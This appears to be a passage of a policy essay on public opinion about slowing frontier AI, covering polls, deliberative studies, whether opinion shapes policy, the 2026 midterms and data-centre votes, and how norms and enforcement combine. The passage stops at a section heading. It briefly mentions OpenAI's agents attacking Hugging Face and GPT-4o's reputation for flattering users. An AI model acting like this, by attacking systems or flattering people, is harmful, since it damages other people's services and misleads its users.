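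The polls also differ in how many people took no side. CBS and Reuters/Ipsos both found 55% in favour of slowing down (or stopping, in CBS's case), but opposition was 44% in the CBS poll and 13% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Nearly everyone in the CBS poll picked one of its four answers, while about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample was unsure or didn't answer. Among people who took a side, support was about 56% in the CBS poll and 81% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

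People can also say that AI is moving too fast without wanting the government or companies to slow it down. The Fox poll asked about the use of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots in schools. It took place months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Safety first, and ahead of China

In the same September poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes the second question as asking about continuing to compete with China, a weaker aim than staying ahead. Either way, the two shares add up to 150%, so at least half of respondents must have agreed with both.

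People can want both safe AI and a lead over other countries without contradiction, so several pollsters have asked which should come first if the two conflict. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority supported stricter rules even when told that the US might lose its lead.

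The majority shrinks when the alternative to racing is a pause. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's summary of its own poll, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity but were split over slowing down and potentially falling behind. Only 48% chose a pause. A pause has obvious downsides that the phrase "safely and responsibly" doesn't suggest. Americans' support for nuclear restraint also fell once researchers spelled out its downsides. Even so, more people in the Politico poll wanted to pause than to continue.

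Polls from campaigning groups need more caution, because the groups choose the questions and decide which results to promote. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whichever alternative they were offered. Because that result held across several versions of the question, it depends less on any one wording.

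### Party and trust

Democrats worry more about the speed of AI than Republicans do, and the gap may be growing. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October the figures were 82% and 59%. The October poll covered only registered voters, so the two polls may not be comparable, and the fall among Republicans is small enough to be sampling error. But the fall may be real, because Trump had rejected a slowdown in September and voters often adopt their party leader's position. The share among independents rose from 59% to 74%, so the summer's accidents probably also changed some minds.

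Democrats and Republicans disagree much less about AI rules than about the speed of AI development. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that similar shares of both parties consider human control of AI a high priority for the government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten adults overall hold that view, while slightly under half consider competing with China a high priority.

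The same public has little faith in either AI companies or the government. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* summarises a Pew survey in which 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it.

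Neither party has gained much from public opinion on AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Labow, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with Democrats on the issue and that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails. AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, which may account for some of the difference between the two polls.

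Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "None of the above". The researchers treat this answer as having no opinion, but a person who had thought carefully and distrusted every option would also have chosen it. More than half of those who named an institution chose a multinational or public-private partnership, although most of the sample also thought it important for the United States to lead. A new regulator could therefore begin with public support for its rules but not for itself, which a powerful company could exploit to weaken it.

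### Europe and China

British opinion looks much like American opinion. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than people. ControlAI is a campaigning group, so the caution about such groups applies here too. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of British respondents said their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% said it was doing too much. As in the United States, few trusted companies or the government to do it well.

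In the rest of Europe, the best surveys ask about AI in general. A Eurobarometer survey published in 2025 found that 62% of people in the EU viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84% thought AI at work needed careful management. This resembles the American wish for both progress and safety.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos' Chinese sample is more urban, educated and wealthy than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The question was also about products and services, so the answers don't show whether Chinese people would object to a limit on frontier AI.

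### Answers from people without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers are non-attitudes, or answers from people who have no real opinion. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more after four years than after two, but they didn't. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest answered more or less at random.

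George Bishop and colleagues later asked people about a Public Affairs Act that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it.

If many respondents have no real opinion, the same poll result could come from a public that strongly favours slowing AI or one that mostly opposes it. Suppose 64% of respondents favour a slowdown, but half of all respondents have no real opinion. If that half answer at random, they contribute 25 points to the total. The other half must contribute 39, so 78% of people with real opinions want a slowdown, and the poll understates their support. But if everyone without a real opinion chooses "slow down" because it sounds prudent, they contribute 50 points, and only 28% of those with real opinions agree.

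Converse's critics have offered more charitable explanations for unstable answers. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions were largely to blame. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind first. Their account fits opinion on AI well. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone in that group might favour a pause after reading about Hugging Face and oppose one after reading about a new cancer drug, without being ignorant or careless.

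### Stability and knowledge

The totals have been fairly steady during 2026. YouGov found 71% saying "too quickly" in May and again in October, and Pew's result in February was within a point of AP-NORC's in September. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. But the totals would also stay steady if 15% of people switched from "too fast" to "about right" and another 15% switched the other way. To test for non-attitudes, pollsters would have to interview the same people again, as Converse's source did.

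Opinion has shifted considerably over longer periods. Dreksler and colleagues note that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. They also complain that the United States has no long-running survey that would show such trends reliably. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

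Research!America (2026) reports that more people saw AI as a risk in 2026 than in 2020 and suggests that the public grew more worried as it learned more. The timing doesn't prove this, because AI also became more capable and AI accidents became more common over the same years. People could have become more worried without understanding AI any better.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on an online survey of 5,154 adults, suggests that many Americans don't understand AI well. Although 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, the average respondent correctly judged only 48% of 12 true-or-false statements about it, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they scored only 49%.

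People can still reach a sensible view without understanding the technology. Arthur Lupia studied a 1988 California vote on five complicated car insurance proposals. Voters who knew little about the details but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters. The AI equivalent might be knowing that the heads of the leading companies have called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed that news. Relying on industry positions works less well here, because the AI companies disagree about what to do and most people don't trust the companies' leaders.

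### What happens when people learn more

In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

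This answers the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. It is weaker evidence about informed opinion, since a few headlines from one side of an argument are more like advertising than education. Greater concern also doesn't necessarily make people want a slowdown or take action. In a 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Environmental damage made them most willing to act, scoring 100 on the researchers' index, while human extinction scored 14.

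Balanced information can also divide people. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. Most Americans then knew almost nothing about it. Without information, people with different cultural values saw its risks and benefits in much the same way. After reading a short, balanced account, people who valued free markets and individual choice became more favourable than those with more egalitarian values. Each group seems to have noticed the facts that suited its outlook. If the same happened with AI, teaching people more about it could widen the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

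A deliberative poll gives people more time and better arguments than an ordinary poll does. Researchers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefings, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab did this with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants came away somewhat more positive about AI's impact. Meta has an interest in that result, though Stanford's involvement makes it more credible. The discussions were about how chatbots should behave, so participants could have come to like chatbots more and still opposed superintelligence.

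Deliberations about energy in Texas and South Korea show how differently people can respond to information about a technology's costs. Texas power companies held eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. At first, 37% wanted to finish them, 28% wanted to abandon them and 36% were undecided. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, 60% wanted to finish them and 40% wanted to abandon them. A small majority of the same citizens also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, so they distinguished between this decision and general policy.

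The best evidence on public opinion about AI rules comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. In 2024 it gave more than 3,000 registered voters a briefing on proposals for regulating AI, then arguments for and against each one. About four in five, including roughly three-quarters of Republicans, supported making certain AI systems pass a government test before use. Support for testing was therefore high even among people who had just read the arguments against it. The program didn't ask for opinions before the briefing, so we can't tell whether the information raised or lowered support.

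### What "informed" can mean

People's views can fairly be called informed if they have heard the best case from each side, know the downsides of each option and give much the same answer when asked again later. Agreement with experts can't be the test, because experts disagree about the most important fact, the probability of a catastrophe. Whoever writes the briefing also has to decide how much space to give to extinction, medical progress and China, and each choice could change the result.

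Few members of the public have formed their views on AI through deliberation, and most probably never will. A deliberative poll of a few hundred people can estimate what the public would think if everyone had time to study the question, but people will still vote on the basis of headlines, party loyalty and recent accidents.

Information does not reliably make people more cautious. Warnings about catastrophe increased concern, but balanced discussions of chatbots made people more favourable, and most South Koreans who studied a halted project decided to finish it. Campaigners therefore cannot count on education to produce support for a long pause. Independent testing is a safer proposal, because large majorities in both parties support it, even after voters hear the objections.

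## Does public opinion change what governments and companies do?

Public opinion can change policy, but a majority in a poll is rarely enough. Opinion has more effect when people care enough about an issue to vote on it, and it stops new policies more easily than it creates them. In November 2026 American voters turned against data centres, though this may affect where data centres are built more than how developers train their models.

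### How closely policy follows opinion

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of whose opinions influence American policy. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each one happened within four years. For each, they estimated support among people at the median and 90th percentile of income, and recorded which side the main interest groups took.

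Bashir (2015) reprints Gilens and Page's central result. Taken alone, middle-income support clearly predicted policy, with a coefficient (a measure of how strongly the chance of a change rises with support) of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added affluent support and interest groups to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, while affluent support had a coefficient of 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and several journalists took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy.

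Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same policies, so it is hard to tell which group influences the government. The correlation between the two groups' support was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir tested their method on simulated data in which he set each group's true influence. When he set the middle group's coefficient at about 0.4, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in more than a fifth of trials.

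Another approach is to look only at the disagreements. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that chance could explain. But the government adopted 37% of the proposed changes that only the affluent favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

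*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) argues that these data cannot separate the influence of different income groups. When Enns treated the public as a whole, both public opinion and the positions of business groups predicted policy, and he could not tell statistically which mattered more. The 90th percentile also meant a family income of only about $155,000 in 2022, which two teachers might earn together. So the data can't measure the influence of billionaires, who supply much of the political money on AI.

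In reply to earlier criticism by Enns, Gilens argued that policy doesn't match middle-class preferences often enough to satisfy the middle class. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agreed that it could be worrying if people got what they wanted only by coincidence. On AI, people may not get what they want even by coincidence, because much of the industry opposes rules that most voters want.

Popular proposals often fail, whoever has the most influence. Bashir reports that in the same data, changes that at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured happened 47% of the time. Support for testing certain AI systems before use is also about 80%. Based on this record alone, a law requiring such tests would have a slightly less than even chance of passing within four years.

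### Why salience matters

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein pooled earlier studies and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests. The effect was stronger for salient issues, meaning those that matter a lot to people when they decide how to vote or act. The overall effect remained strong when the studies accounted for interest groups and parties.

The same level of public support can give a politician reason to back a law or to oppose it, depending on how many people would change their vote over it. Suppose a poll finds that 70% of a senator's voters want an AI law and 30% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 6% of the opponents would change their vote over it, backing the law gains her 1.4 points and loses her 1.8, so she does better to oppose it. If 5% of the supporters would change their vote, backing the law gains her 3.5 points, and she has a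 good reason to back it.

Burstein's figure may be too high, because pollsters tend to ask about issues people already pay attention to. *Democracy's Denominator* instead started with hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement is a good test of what a very popular campaign can achieve. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way each could verify. A pause on frontier AI would similarly require rivals to stop where they are.

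About 70% of Americans supported the nuclear freeze in polls, though fewer did when pollsters raised the possibility of Soviet cheating. On 12 June 1982, as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That autumn, ten states voted on the freeze, and nine approved it.

Congress was harder to persuade. In August 1982 the House of Representatives defeated a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Democrats then gained 26 seats in the midterm elections, and in May 1983 the House passed a resolution by 278 to 149. That resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected a freeze that October by 58 to 40. Within weeks of passing its resolution, the House also voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile, so members could please supporters of both the freeze and the missile. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, backed the freeze and lost 49 states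 to Ronald Reagan, so many people who agreed with the freeze evidently voted on other issues.

Historians disagree about what the nuclear freeze movement achieved. Lawrence Wittner argues that it and the European peace movement pushed Reagan towards arms control, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf credits it with helping to bring his administration into talks on long-range missiles in 1982. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the campaign began, and he signed the 1987 treaty only after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and accepted deep cuts. The movement's demand, a halt to new weapons, never became policy, though it probably deserves some credit for getting talks started and less for their outcome.

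### A veto and a 99–1 vote

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take reasonable care to prevent harm. A month earlier, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had found 70% of Californians in favour of the bill and 13% against. A poll by the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Newsom could therefore have cited a poll in support of either signing or vetoing the bill.

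When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He also had little to fear from voters, since few of them would have followed the bill closely and he could not run for governor again. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress did follow it closely, and they opposed it. A year later Newsom signed the narrower SB 53, so popular support may have helped secure a weaker law.

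On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had already passed a ten-year version of the ban. Senators were more divided than the vote suggests, because some who had supported the ban, including its main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clear they had lost. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the ban, as had child-safety groups. The state officials were defending their own powers, so public opinion was only part of the pressure. Opponents also had the easier task, since they only had to keep the law as it was.

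Trump tried again by executive order that December. By October 2026, majorities wanted AI regulation and Trump had rejected a slowdown. He will not run for office again, but members of his party were up for election that November.

### What voters said in November 2026

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% in the same poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

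Other polls suggest that AI wasn't a decisive issue, despite these figures. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. AI and data centres came tenth out of eleven issues in a recent Gallup poll. The results are compatible, because a voter can consider AI a major factor and still care more about another issue, such as prices. The exit poll also put AI and data centres in one question, so it cannot distinguish fear of superintelligence from fear of higher electricity bills.

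The same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Other outlets counted up to 47 measures, probably because trackers disagreed about what to include and some results came in late. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

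Slade, Stockton and colleagues calculate in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that 77% of the 265,967 votes cast on these measures were for restrictions. However, the measures averaged fewer than 6,000 votes each, and 21 of them were in Ohio. More than half began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many were held where opponents had already organised. National opinion is similar, though. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites an August survey in which 75% opposed data centre development in their own communities.

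### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the election. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, and its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic and Amodei. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still undecided, and that Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won.

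Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who would have won anyway, so its success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, doesn't show that its money had more effect. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25% chance. On average, about 41 of the 48 will win even if the group's money has no effect. Gage counts three competitive general-election races that Leading the Future chose to enter, and its candidates lost all three. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the election that the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

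Public First's record is also hard to interpret, because the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Two other groups campaigned against 11 candidates they saw as too close to the AI industry, and all 11 lost. Most of the 11 were Republicans, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

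The same caution applies to candidates who attacked data centres. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a national moratorium on building them, 17 of whom took a seat from the other party. They do not say how many candidates with the same position lost, so we cannot tell from this figure whether the position helped. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about five points, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The issue may have won him votes, but a strong year for Democrats could also explain much of that margin. A better test would compare candidates who ran against data centres with similar candidates from the same party who didn't.

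The two networks' most expensive fight came in June, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores without winning the seat for an ally. Such spending could still work by frightening other legislators, but election results would not show that effect.

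Reports of the total spending differ by tens of millions of dollars.

| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused groups, as filed by 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan | AI groups' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, from a different tracker |
| At least $117 million | NDTV Profit | $54 million for Leading the Future plus $63 million for Public First, the latter by its own count |

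The first two totals include only races for Congress. The third probably also includes state races, general advertising and running costs. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida. He ended up favouring state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The trackers also include groups outside the two networks, so the gap would be wider if all three totals covered the same groups. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than any of these totals.

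### Would anger about data centres slow frontier AI?

Most of the anger is about data centres and the electricity they use. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that the people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

Local bans can affect frontier developers. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and the largest training sites use far more than that. But these bans do not require a developer to test a model or report an accident, and it can still build in the next county or abroad. The Cato Institute points to Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A data centre overseas is harder for American inspectors to reach, so a local ban could make a later limit on training harder to enforce.

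Similarly, local opposition changed where the MX missiles went but did not stop the programme. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada. Ranchers and the Mormon church objected, and Reagan dropped the plan in 1981. The delay gave opponents in Congress more time, and they later capped the number of missiles at 50. The Air Force put these in existing silos in Wyoming.

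A moratorium covering a whole state or country would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, promised an immediate one in her state, which has more than 400 data centres. If developers could not add computing power for several years, they would have to train fewer or smaller models, although better methods would partly compensate. They could still train dangerous models in their existing data centres.

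Anger about jobs could also lead to laws that don't affect frontier development. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs related to AI. The bill would give voters better information about jobs, but a developer could comply without changing its next model.

Still, politicians do not keep these issues entirely separate. In his victory speech Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. A legislator who won by attacking data centres has little to lose by supporting rules for the models trained in them. This is the most plausible way for public concern about electricity prices to lead to frontier regulation, but it depends on somebody having suitable legislation ready.

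### What the new Congress has proposed

So far the incoming majority has mostly made promises rather than proposed bills. Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc reports. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency and technical standards. Bernie Sanders used the local votes to call for a national ban on data centres.

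The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Wiener takes over the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047. Both new members have experience writing AI laws and dealing with opposition to them. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January expire, so sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill and the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce them.

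Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicts in the syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters more than they fear the industry's money. That may be true of many Democrats, but a strict law would still have to survive a Senate filibuster and Trump's veto, and opponents could stop it at either point. Subpoenas are easier because a committee majority can issue them without the president's approval. Hearings could expose accidents and broken promises, which would damage a developer's reputation even if no law passed.

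### Companies under pressure

Companies have responded most clearly to complaints about data centres. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. In January 2026, after people had complained about electricity bills, it promised to pay enough for power that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills.

AI companies' political spending has changed too. After the fight over Bores and strong objections from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. These decisions affect how the industry pursues its interests, but they don't make its models safer.

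There is less evidence that public pressure has slowed frontier development. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents, and Anthropic said it delayed a training run for security and alignment reasons. Worry about public anger may have contributed, but neither company has given outsiders a way to tell.

The customers who complain loudest can push an AI company toward a riskier product, even if most Americans want more caution. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattering people. Users who were attached to it protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

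Employees have had more success, because a company cannot easily replace them. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

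## Can any one mechanism work alone?

Norms could work alone if every developer feared the outcome of a race, enforcement if developers never gained from breaking the rules, and public opinion if people kept up the pressure for years. None of these conditions is likely to hold for long in frontier AI. Combining the mechanisms is more promising, though a badly designed penalty can weaken a norm that was working.

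### What each could do alone

The case for norms is that frontier AI has few developers and a catastrophe would hurt all of them. If they all believe this, each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, and no regulator has to threaten anyone. Norms can also spread faster than laws. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, told Huamani and Chan in September that competing chief executives had found common ground within days.

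One developer that doesn't share the fear can undo this. In the opinion piece *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, engineering professor Philippe Fauchet (2026) argues that somebody is always willing to cut corners and that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

One reply is that a holdout matters only if it can catch up. If it is 18 months behind, the leaders can stop for a year and still be ahead. This is a good argument for a short pause, but not for a limit that has to last until researchers know how to control much more capable systems, because nobody knows how long that will take.

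Enforcement doesn't depend on what a developer believes, so it can stop a holdout that doesn't fear disaster or care about its reputation. A government can also make prohibited conduct impossible. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested to Huamani and Chan that governments could limit AI companies' access to the electricity and water that data centres need.

Enforcement depends on officials who follow norms themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that a legal system can survive if ordinary citizens obey only out of fear, but not if its officials do. An inspector who reports a powerful company and a judge who ignores a call from the president are both following norms. So a system that relies on enforcement alone usually still needs norms, but officials have to hold them instead of developers. That is still an improvement, because an inspector gains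 nothing from releasing a dangerous model and needs less conscience to resist it. However, there are no such officials to enforce rules between the United States and China.

A determined public can put pressure on companies and governments at the same time. In the 1970s American shoppers stopped buying many spray cans because the gas inside damaged the ozone layer, before any federal law required them to. Frontier AI is harder to boycott because a customer can read the label on a spray can but can't see whether a developer used its newest model to build the next one. People also lose interest, and many live in countries where they cannot vote out their government.

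Defenders of public pressure can answer that people who set up an inspectorate while they still care don't need to watch developers constantly. I think this is right, but it means public opinion works by creating enforcement.

### An example with three developers

The compliance condition from the first section, *r* + *pF* ≥ *g*, can show how the mechanisms support each other. Here *r* is what a developer would lose through conscience and reputation by breaking the rule, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule. In an illustrative case, developers A, B and C have *r* = 11, 12 and 1, while *p* is 0.3 and *F* is 32. At first *g* is 10 for each, but once one developer breaks the rule, *g* rises to 16 for the others, because they would now fall behind by complying.

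| What restrains them | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms alone | 11 | 12 | 1 | C breaks the rule, then A and B follow |
| Enforcement alone (*r* = 0) | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | All three break the rule |
| Both | 20.6 | 21.6 | 10.6 | All three comply |
| Both, but public backing fades and *p* falls to 0.1 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 4.2 | C breaks the rule, then A and B follow |

With norms alone, A and B would comply if C did, but C breaks the rule, and their 11 and 12 then fall short of 16. Penalties alone fall just short of 10 for everyone. The two mechanisms together get everyone to comply, but C does so by a margin of only 0.6 and would break the rule if *p* fell below about 0.28.

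A smaller loss of public backing would do less damage. If *p* fell to 0.2, C would break the rule, but A and B, scoring 17.4 and 18.4, would still follow it. Whether that is enough depends on whether C could cause a catastrophe by itself.

The result also depends on the size of the penalty. If *F* were 34 instead of 32, *pF* would be 10.2, and enforcement alone would make all three developers comply. So the example does not prove that governance always needs more than one mechanism. But if one developer broke the rule by mistake, an expected penalty of 10.2 would not stop the others from breaking it too. Enforcement alone would need a penalty of at least 16 ÷ 0.3, or about 53, to stop them. With a penalty of 32, A and B would still comply after another developer's mistake, because their norms raise the total deterrent they face above 16, but C would not. Norms therefore let a government restrain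 A and B with smaller penalties and less certain detection.

### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

Adding the two numbers assumes that a regulator can threaten a developer without losing its goodwill. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose a way to do this. They think business executives have both a profit-maximising side and a law-abiding side, and that either can prevail. Companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but one that mostly punishes will insult the people who meant to comply and spend money in court that could have gone to inspections.

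Their answer is tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates until a company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, arranges a regulator's possible responses in a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with persuasion. A company that still refuses to comply receives a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then a criminal prosecution. If none of these works, the regulator suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. The company has a reason to settle early because it knows that harsher penalties can follow.

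Intermediate powers matter because a regulator with only one drastic power often can't use it. Braithwaite gives the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible except after an extraordinary offence. The Sanders–Casar bill's power to dissolve a company could have the same problem. The European Commission has a better range of powers, from requesting information to having a model withdrawn, though it has yet to go beyond requesting information.

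Ayres and Braithwaite also describe enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and the government approves them and steps in if the companies fail to enforce them. California's SB 53 is similar but does not require the government to approve the rules.

The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues found that some had enormous powers that they almost never used. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over other banks. Companies may have given way because they knew about these powers, or the regulators may have been timid. Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not measure how effective the agencies were. He now lists later supporting studies on his website, including the 2016 review of corporate crime by Schell-Busey and colleagues. That review favours a mixture of methods, which is not quite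 the same as favouring persuasion first.

Braithwaite recommends relying heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI. But under tit-for-tat, a regulator responds only after a company has cheated. A regulator can usually tolerate one late incident report, but if the first breach produces an AI that nobody can control, the regulator will have no chance to respond. It therefore makes sense to start with persuasion for reporting and routine testing, but developers should need permission before the most dangerous training runs.

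Threats at the top can also backfire. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to a regime was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. Movements with a violent wing also did worse than those that stayed nonviolent. These findings are more relevant to protests against AI companies than to treaties between states, and they give campaigners good reason to keep violence out of their movement.

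### When a fine weakens a norm

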